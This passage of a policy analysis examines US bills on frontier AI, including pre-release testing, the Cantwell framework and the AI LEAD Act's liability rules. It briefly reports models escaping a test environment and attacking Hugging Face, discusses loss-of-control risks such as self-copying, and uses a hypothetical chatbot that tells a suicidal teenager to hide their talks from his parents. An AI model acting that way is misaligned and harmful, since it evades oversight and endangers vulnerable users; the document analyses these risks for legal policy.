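| Knowingly deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited | Up to 10 years in prison | Federal prosecutors |
| Any violation | "Appropriate relief" from a federal court, which would presumably include an injunction | Attorney General |

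A developer that skipped the test might never receive a prohibition. Without one, its executives would face no prison term under the bill, though the company would face fines and probably an injunction. A developer that cooperated, failed the review and released its model anyway would face much more severe penalties.

All the fines would go to the government, and the bill contains no private right of action. It also has no clause that displaces state law or specifies how much weight a court should give the office's decision not to prohibit a model. The poisoned woman's family would be in much the same position as under the framework. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

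### Why damages may come too late

The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, welcomed the "first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI systems". The best argument for such oversight is that a company can pay no more in damages than it has, however large the harm.

A developer worth $20 billion might be deciding whether to add a $100 million safeguard to a model. If releasing the model without it created a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion, so the safeguard would be well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss would be only $20 million. If it considered only liability, it would skip the safeguard. A rule that forbids release without the safeguard doesn't depend on how much money the developer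 has.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published in Common Dreams in October 2026, discusses limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. After a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds or compensation funds can pay the victims. The article argues that these remedies fail when the harm is too catastrophic for money to make up for, and that only regulation before the fact works in such cases, including a legal power to halt an activity.

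That conclusion seems too strong. Liability still gives a company a reason to prevent the many harms it could afford to pay for, and the largest developers can afford a great deal. The same article cites a report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was seeking a valuation near $2 trillion. The bill's maximum fine of $365 million a year is tiny by comparison. However, market value is not cash, and much of it could disappear as soon as a company's model helped cause a disaster. Victims would also have to trace the attack to a particular model and overcome the argument that the attacker was to blame, so even a rich developer could expect to pay for less than the full harm.

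The prison term answers part of the problem of limited liability, since an executive cannot pass a sentence on to the shareholders.

### What a test before release can miss

The senators asked for comments by May 17, 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, called the framework "an excellent first step" but said it covered only misuse. MIRI said it left out the danger that developers would lose control of a system, so that even well-meaning users could cause a catastrophe. MIRI wanted tests for what it called risks from model autonomy, such as a model copying itself to another computer or launching a cyberattack to obtain resources. It wanted these tests during development too, because such a model could be dangerous before anyone released it.

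This objection grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The office's power under the 2024 bill to prohibit deployment would not have helped, since the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody.

In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Chris MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The bill's text only partly supports this. The office would set standards for mitigating the listed risks during training, which could in principle cover a model that hacks on its own initiative. But the findings are about terrorists, hostile states and other bad actors, and the Under Secretary could not require evaluations for any risk outside the list, so a model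 that deceived its operators in ways that didn't involve weapons or computer security would pass.

MIRI made two further criticisms that also apply to the bill. It wanted external audits so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework", but under the bill the developer runs the test, and the Under Secretary assesses the results and may ask for more material. MIRI also estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, and the new model would fall outside the bill. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to lower the threshold quickly, but the bill has the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

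MIRI's comment raises a more difficult problem for anyone who favors approval before release. MIRI wrote that researchers do not yet know how to tell whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do. A clean result might mean that a model is safe or that the testers asked the wrong questions. Uncertain results may well be the norm, in which case the rule for what happens when the office cannot decide matters a great deal. In *Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed that the developer should have to prove its system suitable for release. The 2024 bill instead requires the office to show that a system is unsuitable.

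### Who should be able to stop a release

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing for different reasons in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body, and that industry or its opponents would put political pressure on that body. He also considers a license "too deep a concentration of power". The Romney group's narrow list of risks partly addresses the first objection but not the others.

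In 2026 the United States got something like an approval system without a statute. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The program was formally voluntary, but the administration then cut off public access to Anthropic's newest model and had OpenAI limit its own to a small group of companies. Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He thought the government would therefore refuse every request until it had a standard. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that by September the administration had finished its testing framework but was keeping it confidential.

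This is good evidence against unwritten approval but weaker evidence against approval under a statute. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She wants published thresholds, time limits and accountability. The 2024 bill does fairly well on the first two, with a numerical threshold and a 90-day limit. It does less well on accountability, since appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issues the prohibition. The office would also have needed expert staff, and Ball doubts that the current administration has enough.

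Another way to limit the regulator's power is to involve a judge. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* that Anthropic has lobbied for a bill under which independent evaluators would warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release. The danger would have to carry a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured. The proposal would protect developers from arbitrary refusals much better than the 2024 bill does, but it would put the burden of proof on the government in a field where conclusive evidence is hard to get.

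### Cantwell's framework of October 2026

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Commerce Committee when it received the Romney group's bill. In 2026 she co-sponsored a much milder bill directing NIST's center for AI standards to develop voluntary tests, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, she argued at a hearing for federal testing and against letting companies certify themselves. On October 7 she published her own framework.

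The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) covers the weapons and cyber risks in the Romney group's framework and adds the risks MIRI had wanted included. NIST would have to write standards that address loss of human control, automated self-improvement, and AI agents that escape secure testing environments. The standards would apply to systems "that could cause catastrophic harm", a category that depends on what a model can do. Both government and outside experts would carry out continuous testing.

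The framework also covers subjects that the Romney group had left to others, including protections for children, money for worker training, and human review when AI influences decisions about jobs, health care or credit. This breadth may make a bill harder to pass, though an aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell wants developers to hold back a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. A model without a completed audit would stay off the market, so the default is closer to the April 2024 framework than to the December bill. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, notes that the later section on auditing doesn't repeat this condition, and worries that mandatory audits would create an "FDA for AI". It would prefer NIST standards to stay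 voluntary, as they usually are. The opening statement is fairly clear, however, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* also describes the audits as coming before release. It is less clear who could stop a company that ignored a bad audit, since NIST sets standards and does not normally enforce them.

Cantwell has not settled the penalties, but the aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Developers would have to disclose material risks and report serious incidents, including failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over an agent. Like the public database in the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, these reports could help an injured person in court if the eventual bill made them public or let judges see them.

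As in 2024, the plan for preventing catastrophes did not include compensation for victims. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat proposed separate draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

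## What a claimant must prove under the AI LEAD Act

The Hawley–Blumenthal framework called for a right to sue for injured people but didn't settle what they would have to prove. In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which sets out the elements of a claim in some detail. Their two-part summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that it does not prescribe steps for building an AI system. The bill would classify AI systems as products and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful.

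### What counts as an AI system, a design and a harm

The U.S. Senate text defines an AI system as any software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" toward a set objective. It may use machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods", whether or not it changes over time. The bill sets no threshold for computing power, revenue or number of users, so it would cover a leading chatbot, a bank's credit-scoring formula and arguably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, which would include a student who posts a script for predicting the weather.

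The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is much narrower than the AI LEAD Act. It covers only models that work across several kinds of mental task and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. Broad coverage is less of a problem in a liability bill than in a licensing bill, because the developer owes nothing until somebody is hurt. But the AI LEAD Act would still bring a great deal of ordinary software under federal product liability rules, and the sponsors' summary doesn't suggest that they were concerned about ordinary software.

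Senators Durbin and Hawley define a system's design as its "intended or known material characteristics" and the usual result of the intended development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear". Design also includes the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model). Much of this wording matches the *Product Liability Act*, a model state law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, also traces part of the bill to the ALEC model. The senators deleted the word "physical" from ALEC's definition, replaced "manufacturing" with "development" and added the clause on unexpected behaviors.

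Because of that clause, a developer could not argue that a harmful behavior was outside the design merely because nobody built it in. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the behavior, since the bill's rules on negligent design and warnings depend on whether a risk was foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would treat harmful outputs as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw them.

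The bill's definition of harm includes physical injury, illness, death, and damage to property other than the product itself, which are the usual harms in product cases. It also includes financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". But ALEC excludes commercial loss and allows recovery for emotional harm only alongside a related physical injury. If an AI tool misread a shop's stock levels and the shop lost $200,000 in sales, the shop could sue under the federal bill even though nobody was hurt.

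Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for the defense side, asks what distortion of behavior is and how a claimant would prove it. A teenager who stops seeing his friends at a chatbot's repeated urging might qualify, but the bill gives no example. It is also unclear whether "highly offensive" limits only claims for distortion or also claims for anguish and distress.

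### The four routes

Under Section 101, a claimant can hold a developer liable on any one of four grounds. Whichever ground she uses, she must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

| Route | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Must she identify a safer design? | Relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Sale or distribution |
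| Negligent warning | Yes | No, but she must show that a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk | When the product left the developer's control |
| Breach of express warranty | No | No | None stated |
| Defective condition | No | Unclear | Sale or distribution |

Lanphear notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Such defects are rare in AI models, but if a server fault switched off the safety filter for a few hundred users, those users would have to argue that the fault was a defective condition.

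Companion chatbots are a good test of the four routes because the bill's findings mention teenagers who died "after being exploited" by one. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists four chatbot lawsuits filed in August and September 2025 on behalf of children aged 13 to 16, including one against OpenAI over the death of a 16-year-old. These are allegations, and Lanphear objects that the senators based findings on them before any court had decided who was liable.

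Suppose a 16-year-old boy joins a companion app in January 2026. In March the company, which built both the app and its model, updates the model to sound more affectionate. By June he has told the chatbot several times that he wants to hurt himself. It has replied with sympathy and asked him to keep their conversations from his parents, but it has never mentioned a crisis line. He injures himself and survives, and his parents sue on his behalf.

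### Negligent design

Parents suing over a chatbot's alleged injury to their child would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing the chatbot and that this failure was "a proximate cause" of the injury. The word "a" means the failure need not be the only cause. The company would still point to bullying, illness or trouble at home, so the parents would need medical records and a dated transcript showing how the child's condition changed as the conversations did.

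A claimant would also have to prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that omitting this design made the product "not reasonably safe". The senators took this wording from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts often follow the institute's summaries but don't have to.

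The best argument for the requirement is that every useful product carries some risk. The Product Liability Advisory Council (2023), a manufacturers' association, made this argument in a brief to West Virginia's highest court. A car that could not reach highway speed would be safer, but few people would want it. To tell whether a maker chose badly, a jury must compare the design with another the maker could have used. Without that comparison, the Council argued, the maker becomes an insurer against every accident.

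The parents' alternative design could be a filter that detects talk of self-harm and shows a crisis line, or a rule that ends the affectionate persona when a user appears to be a minor. The February version of the model may be the strongest candidate, because the company had been running it a month earlier, which shows it was feasible. An expert could replay the boy's messages to both versions many times and compare the replies, since a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. The company might respond that the older version was worse at helping other users, or that a filter would interrupt thousands of harmless conversations.

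The company would hold most of the evidence of carelessness. The parents would want the test results from before the March update, any internal warnings about it, and the company's reasons for releasing it. Because the bill counts testing as part of design, skipping tests with simulated distressed teenagers could itself be a failure of care, but the parents would still have to show that the tests would have led to a safer chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep such records for at least six years and would let a court draw conclusions against a company that could not produce them. The AI LEAD Act has no such rule, so the parents would depend on ordinary evidence and discovery rules.

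### Proving a defect without a safer design

The Product Liability Advisory Council's brief concedes three situations in which the Restatement does not require an alternative design, and the senators included all three in the AI LEAD Act.

One option is to prove that the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a term that Leake & Andersson point out the bill does not expressly define. The Council describes the Restatement's equivalent as a product so dangerous, and of so little social value, that nobody should market it. A companion chatbot that comforts many lonely adults would probably not meet that test. The parents would have a better chance challenging a narrower design, a persona tuned to keep distressed minors talking. An internal document showing that the company measured and increased how long these users spent in the app would be strong evidence. But a judge might insist on assessing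 the app as a whole.

A court may also infer from the circumstances that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that "ordinarily occurs" because of a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This inference works well for a kettle that explodes on first use. Lanphear doubts that it suits AI, because what a large model ordinarily does depends on its training data, guardrails, where it runs and what the user types.

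In the boy's case, much would depend on how the court described the incident. The description "a 16-year-old injured himself" would not support the inference, because teenagers harm themselves for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. "A chatbot told a child in crisis to hide it from his parents" might, especially if the parents could show that competing chatbots rarely do this.

Lanphear also says the rule would help claimants more than the usual state version, which requires them to exclude reasonable secondary causes. That may be true in some states, but the bill closely follows the Restatement's rule. West Virginia's highest court has cited that rule for the view that a claimant need not eliminate every other possible cause, as the Council's brief acknowledges.

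Finally, violating a product safety statute or regulation would make the system defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favor. Lanphear calls this provision "biased" and more aggressive than the European Union's new product liability directive, which presumes a defect in such cases. But the sponsors did not invent this imbalance. The Council, which represents manufacturers, itself lists violation of a government safety standard among the ways to prove a design defect.

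The GUARD Act, a pending bill to bar minors from AI companions, shows how a claimant could use a product safety statute to prove a defect under the AI LEAD Act. Senators backed the GUARD Act in committee after parents testified that chatbots had allegedly pushed their children toward self-harm, according to HNGN's *Senate Panel Unanimously Advances Bill to Ban AI Companion Chatbots for Children* (2026). If it were law and a company let a boy use its chatbot without an age check, his parents could argue that the chatbot was defective with respect to self-harm. They would need the company's registration records rather than an expert on model design. If he had instead used his older brother's verified account, the company could offer its compliance as evidence, though a jury could still find a defect. The AI LEAD Act does not define a product safety statute, so it is open to dispute whether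 laws that only require developers to publish safety plans would count.

The senators awkwardly attached the inference and the statutory rule to negligent design. Both help a claimant prove a defect, but the listed elements of negligent design are carelessness and causation. Under a literal reading, the parents could prove that the company broke the GUARD Act and still lose because they had not shown that it was careless. A judge would probably treat the violation as strong evidence of carelessness, as many already do. Strict liability, where the defect is the central element, has no equivalent rules.

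### Failure to warn

In a warning claim, the claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings, and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. The claimant must also show that reasonable warnings could have reduced the foreseeable risk and that leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. An adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given, allowing for what an ordinary user already knows.

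The parents would have to prove that the company knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. By 2026 this should not be very hard to prove against the maker of a companion app, because the 2025 lawsuits were public and the company would presumably have its own complaint logs and test results. A small developer whose model produced a behavior nobody had seen before would have a much stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the risk.

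Causation would probably be the hardest element. The parents could easily show that the warning was inadequate, because a notice that the user is talking to a machine does not address self-harm. But the company could argue that a distressed teenager who dismissed every other pop-up would have dismissed a better warning too. The parents could testify that they would have deleted the app if it had warned them. The company might reply that the bill measures a warning by what an ordinary user needs, and the parents were not users. That reply seems weak, because a reasonably prudent company that expects teenagers to use its app might well warn their parents.

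A developer has a defense if the risk was open and obvious to the user, judged by what ordinary users commonly know. The bill presumes that a risk is not open and obvious to anyone under 18. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes the defense as "unavailable" for minors. That overstates the rule, because a presumption can normally be rebutted. A developer could try to show, for example, that the risk of relying on a chatbot in a crisis is obvious even to teenagers. But evidence that a particular teenager understood the risk might not be enough, because the bill omits a provision in ALEC's model act that also protects a maker when the user actually knew of the danger.

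The presumption depends on the user's real age, so the company could not avoid it by showing that the boy had entered a false birth date.

The bill's rule on safety statutes also applies to warning claims. Violating an applicable statute makes the warnings inadequate for the risks that statute addresses, but complying with it does not rule out a defect.

### Breach of express warranty

The bill defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the product. The claimant must prove that the developer made the warranty, that the product did not conform to it, and that this was a proximate cause of the harm. The claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless or that a safer design was available.

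If the app's store page had promised that the chatbot "recognizes users in crisis and connects them with help", this might be the parents' easiest claim. They would need the transcript and a dated copy of the page, and they would have to persuade a jury that a referral to a crisis line would probably have prevented the injury.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant would not need to have read a company's promise about its product. The act requires only that the product's failure to match the promise caused the harm, whereas ALEC's model act requires the claimant to have reasonably relied on a warranty about the product's safety. Much of what AI companies publish about their safety measures would therefore become possible evidence.

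Vague statements would be harder to judge. ALEC excludes general opinion or praise from the facts that can support a warranty claim. The federal bill has no such exclusion, so a court would have to decide whether "a safe space for everyone" is a "material, positive statement". Many courts would probably dismiss it as sales talk. Precise claims about test results may also fail as warranties. If the company had reported that its model gave a safe reply in 99 percent of tests, the report could be accurate even though the model gave this boy an unsafe reply. Developers could reduce their liability risk by publishing less about safety, which would be an unfortunate side effect of the rule.

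### Strict liability and the alternative design

Under the fourth route, the parents must prove that the chatbot was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" during foreseeable use or misuse, and that this condition was a proximate cause of the harm. The company would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", and even if the boy had no contract with it. Hawley's later bill on AI agents requires proof of fault.

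Leake & Andersson observe that the only express exception is for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The exception would not help a company that runs its own app. The company could still deny that the chatbot was defective, blame another cause, or argue that the boy misused the app in an unforeseeable way, though a teenager lying about his age is surely foreseeable. The bill has no rule on reducing damages when a claimant shares the fault, so a court would have to supply one.

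The parents may be able to challenge the chatbot's design without naming a safer one by suing in strict liability under subsection (a)(4). The bill requires an alternative design in any action alleging that a product "is unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design, as described in subsection (a)(1)", and subsection (a)(1) covers negligent design. The rules on warnings refer back to the warning route and the strict liability rules to the strict liability route, so it would be natural to read the design rules as applying only to negligent design claims.

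The company would reply that only (a)(4), and not (a)(1), mentions an unreasonably dangerous product. It would argue that the requirement therefore covers every claim that a design is unreasonably dangerous, whichever route the claimant chooses, and that otherwise claimants would have no reason to prove negligent design.

ALEC's model act probably explains the mismatch. It applies one standard to all product claims, whether the product was "unreasonably dangerous," and its alternative-design rule opens with almost the same words as the federal one. The senators seem to have moved that sentence into a bill with four separate routes to liability and attached it to the negligence route. If so, they may not have decided to exempt strict liability claims. The parents still have the better textual argument, because the reference to (a)(1) would have very little effect on the company's reading.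 The exemption would depart from existing law. The Product Liability Advisory Council treats an alternative design as a standard requirement under strict liability, and says that an overwhelming majority of the states that have addressed the issue require one for negligence claims too.

Even if the parents escaped the requirement, they would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and the bill has no general test for defectiveness under strict liability. The bill's phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" comes from the previous edition of the Restatement, from the 1960s. Courts often applied that edition by asking whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half the states have since dropped or restricted that test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving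 at Reasonable Alternative Design*, argue that the test cannot work on its own. They drafted the later Restatement, so they are defending their own rule, but a federal judge might well agree with them. If the judge instead weighed the chatbot's risks against its benefits, the parents would probably still need a safer version to compare it with.

In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) defends a form of the consumer expectations test for reasons specific to AI. Under the later Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from what its maker intended. An airbag that deploys exactly when its sensors are set to trigger it has worked as intended, even if the passenger is hurt. But a developer may build a filter simply to "filter harmful content", so every harmful reply that gets through departs from that intention. The developer would be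 strictly liable for every failure, however carefully it had built the filter, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

His solution is to ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning, given that they would not expect it to catch everything. A court could adopt this test because the bill leaves "defective condition" undefined. The test would probably help a company that was candid about its filter's limits, but it would help the parents if the company had advertised the app to teenagers as safe. The parents' main evidence would be the transcript, the marketing and testimony about what users of such apps expect. They would not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

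Under the AI LEAD Act, the parents could plead both strict liability and negligence. They would have good reason to, because the helpful rules on circumstantial evidence apply only to negligent design, while the rule that care is no defense applies only to strict liability. In a lawsuit over a teenager who died in April 2025, the family pleaded both, each for design and for warnings, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

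### The date of sale for a model that changes

The bill judges a design "at the time of sale or distribution". This is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a kettle, because a chatbot usually stays on the company's servers and the user receives only access to it. Barnes & Thornburg expects defects at the time of sale to be hard to identify when a product learns.

If distribution means the day the boy joined the app, the court would examine the January version, which predates the affectionate model, and his parents would probably lose both the negligent design and the strict liability claims. If each update is a new distribution, the court would examine the March version, and both claims could proceed. The second reading seems better. The bill treats fine-tuning as part of design, and a developer's own update cannot be a "substantial modification", which covers only changes the developer neither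 authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The first reading would also let a company release a mild version and later make it more dangerous without being liable for the change.

Treating updates as new distributions would not cover every change, because some chatbots store what users tell them and adapt their replies without a new release. UIC Law Library warns that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data. If the boy's chatbot had become manipulative in this way, the parents would argue that this tendency was already part of the March design, since design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". That argument is stronger under strict liability than under negligent design, where they would also have to show that the risk was foreseeable.

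ALEC's text judges both designs and warnings by what the maker knew when the product left its control. The AI LEAD Act changes the date to "sale or distribution" for designs but keeps ALEC's date for warnings. A model on the company's own servers never leaves its control, so under a literal reading the parents could never prove what the company knew at that moment, and every online chatbot would be exempt from warning claims. A court would almost certainly reject that result. It could use the date of the last update, or it could count everything the company learned while it was still running the chatbot. If 40 similar complaints had arrived in April, only the second approach would count them. That approach fits the text better because the company kept control throughout.

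The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses these problems more directly than the AI LEAD Act. It treats a model delivered as a service as a product, assesses the foreseeability of third-party changes as of "release or last update", and has courts consider whether the developer monitored the model and retested it after material changes. Under the Act, claimants would have to argue that reasonable care in designing a model includes monitoring and retesting it while the company continues to work on the design.

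## Who pays and who may sue under the AI LEAD Act

The injured teenager's parents could sue only one company because it had built both the app and the model. Many businesses license a model from another company, and sections 102 and 302 of the AI LEAD Act then determine which of the two pays.

Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a general customer-service model. The license forbids medical use, but the chain retrains the model to recommend drug doses. A customer follows the model's advice, her kidneys fail, and a jury puts her harm at $2 million.

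### When a deployer is liable

Under the U.S. Senate text, a business that licenses an AI system is not liable merely for using it, but it is liable as a developer if it makes a substantial modification or intentionally misuses the system in a way that is "the proximate cause" of the harm. The pharmacy's retraining looks like a substantial modification, because it was deliberate and changed what the model was for. But the definition excludes changes the developer reasonably anticipated. If the developer knew that other pharmacies had ignored the same license term, the pharmacy could argue that the developer alone is liable.

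The misuse ground would be harder to prove. A developer is liable if its failure was "a" proximate cause, but misuse must be "the" proximate cause, so the pharmacy could avoid liability on this ground by showing that the model was also defective. A use the developer intended is neither misuse nor modification. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, a court infers one from the target market and how the developer distributed the product. This gives developers a good reason to publish narrow lists of permitted uses.

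Section 102 does not make a deployer liable for ordinary carelessness. If the developer had sold the model for dosing advice and the pharmacy had ignored 50 complaints about wrong doses, the court would have to dismiss the pharmacy from the case if the pharmacy asked, provided the developer was a party, was subject to the court's jurisdiction and could pay a likely judgment. The customer could still sue the pharmacy for negligence under state law. The gap in section 102 is surprising because a deployer often decides whether a human checks the model's advice before a customer sees it.

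### Dividing $2 million

If the jury attributes 60 percent of the harm to the developer, whose model generated the false dose, and 40 percent to the pharmacy, which retrained the model, the developer's share is $1.2 million and the pharmacy's is $800,000. The customer receives the full $2 million if both can pay.

The result would be much less certain if the developer were insolvent. Defendants who are jointly and severally liable normally each owe the whole judgment, so a claimant can collect all of it from any one that can pay. Section 302(c) instead makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, the pharmacy would owe only $800,000, even if the developer could not pay its share.

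On that reading, the words "jointly and severally" have almost no effect. They might matter if two companies had built the model together, since each could then owe the whole $1.2 million. Durbin and Hawley's summary leaves out the word "portion" and describes ordinary joint and several liability, which suggests they did not mean to limit it. But a court would probably follow the bill's text over the summary.

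Section 302(a) would often let the customer recover the developer's share of the damages from the deployer. If the developer is not a party because it is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. The pharmacy would then owe the developer's $1.2 million as well as its own $800,000. It could seek indemnity from the developer for the $1.2 million, plus a proportionate share of its legal fees. But if the bankrupt developer paid its creditors 10% of what it owed them, the pharmacy would recover $120,000 of the damages and be left paying the other $1.88 million.

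This rule applies only if the developer "is not a party". If the customer also sued the insolvent developer, the pharmacy could argue that it owed only its own share, so her lawyer should probably leave the developer out of the suit.

| Situation | Developer pays | Pharmacy pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer solvent | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |
| Developer insolvent and not a party | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
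| Developer insolvent but a party, literal reading | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Developer insolvent but a party, ordinary joint and several liability | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

A pharmacy that had done nothing wrong could also owe the full $2 million if the developer was insolvent. That is harsh, though many states have a similar rule for shops that sell defective products. The usual justification is that a business, unlike a customer, can check its supplier's finances or buy insurance.

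### Contract terms that waive rights

Section 201 would bar developers and deployers from using contract terms that waive any right, prohibit "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability, and would make such terms unenforceable. If an app charged $20 a month and its terms capped damages at the past year's fees, a user with $2 million in medical costs could ignore the $240 cap.

The bill's effect on compulsory arbitration is less certain. Its wording seems to cover clauses that send disputes to a private arbitrator, because they rule out a forum, and bans on class actions, because they rule out a procedure. But the bill never mentions arbitration, and the Supreme Court has often enforced arbitration clauses where Congress had not clearly overridden the Federal Arbitration Act. Hawley's bill on personal data expressly voids arbitration agreements made before a dispute, and a company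 would argue that he could have used the same language here.

The ban also covers contracts between developers and deployers. A license that made the pharmacy give up its right to indemnity would be unenforceable. A license that made the pharmacy reimburse the developer for any judgment is a harder case, because it would shift the cost to the pharmacy without changing the customer's rights. A court would have to decide whether it "unreasonably limits liability".

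### Plaintiffs, remedies and time limits

Section 301 lets the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals (or their legal representatives) and classes of individuals sue in federal court. Remedies include injunctions, damages, restitution and reasonable attorney's fees.

Only the US Attorney General may seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount or maximum. It also doesn't mention punitive damages, which the data bill expressly allows.

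The AI LEAD Act might not let corporations sue, a gap its sponsors may not have intended. The title of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the bill defines a claimant as any "person", which includes corporations. But section 301 gives the right to sue to individuals, and the bill's definition of a person lists individuals and corporations separately. If an AI tool cost a shop $200,000 in sales, a sole owner could sue, but an incorporated shop might not be able to. A court might rely on the title and the definition of a claimant to let the company sue, but that would go against the plain words of section 301.

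A claimant has four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a minor, the four years start at 18, so a boy injured at 16 who turned 18 in March 2028 could sue until March 2032. His parents' own claim for the loss of his companionship would not get the extra time. Filing a complaint also pauses the four-year period until final judgment. If a court dismissed a pharmacy from a customer's suit and the developer then went bankrupt, the customer would probably still have time to bring the pharmacy back into the suit.

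Section 501 applies the Act to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. If the Act had become law in January 2026, an adult who discovered an injury in March 2022 would have had two months left to sue, and one who discovered an injury in 2021 would have been too late.

### Developers outside the United States

Title IV would require a foreign developer, before offering an AI system in the United States, to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The US Attorney General would keep a public list of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one. The bill requires the agent to be a "permanent resident", which normally means a noncitizen with a green card, though a court would surely accept a citizen.

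The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, praises the rule, which Senator Marsha Blackburn copied into a later draft. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), it explains that suing a Chinese developer with no American office now means serving papers under the Hague Convention, which is especially slow in China. A US agent would solve that problem but would not make the developer pay. If the developer had no assets in the United States, the customer would probably have to rely on the rule that makes the deployer liable instead. An American business that built a product on a Chinese model would therefore take on much of the developer's legal risk.

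### The case for the Act

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a release from Hawley's office, Hawley defended the Act's reliance on lawsuits by comparing AI to a toy car. Parents can sue the maker if the toy breaks and injures a child, and he asked why AI should be different. Durbin said opening the courts would force companies to develop products with safety in mind.

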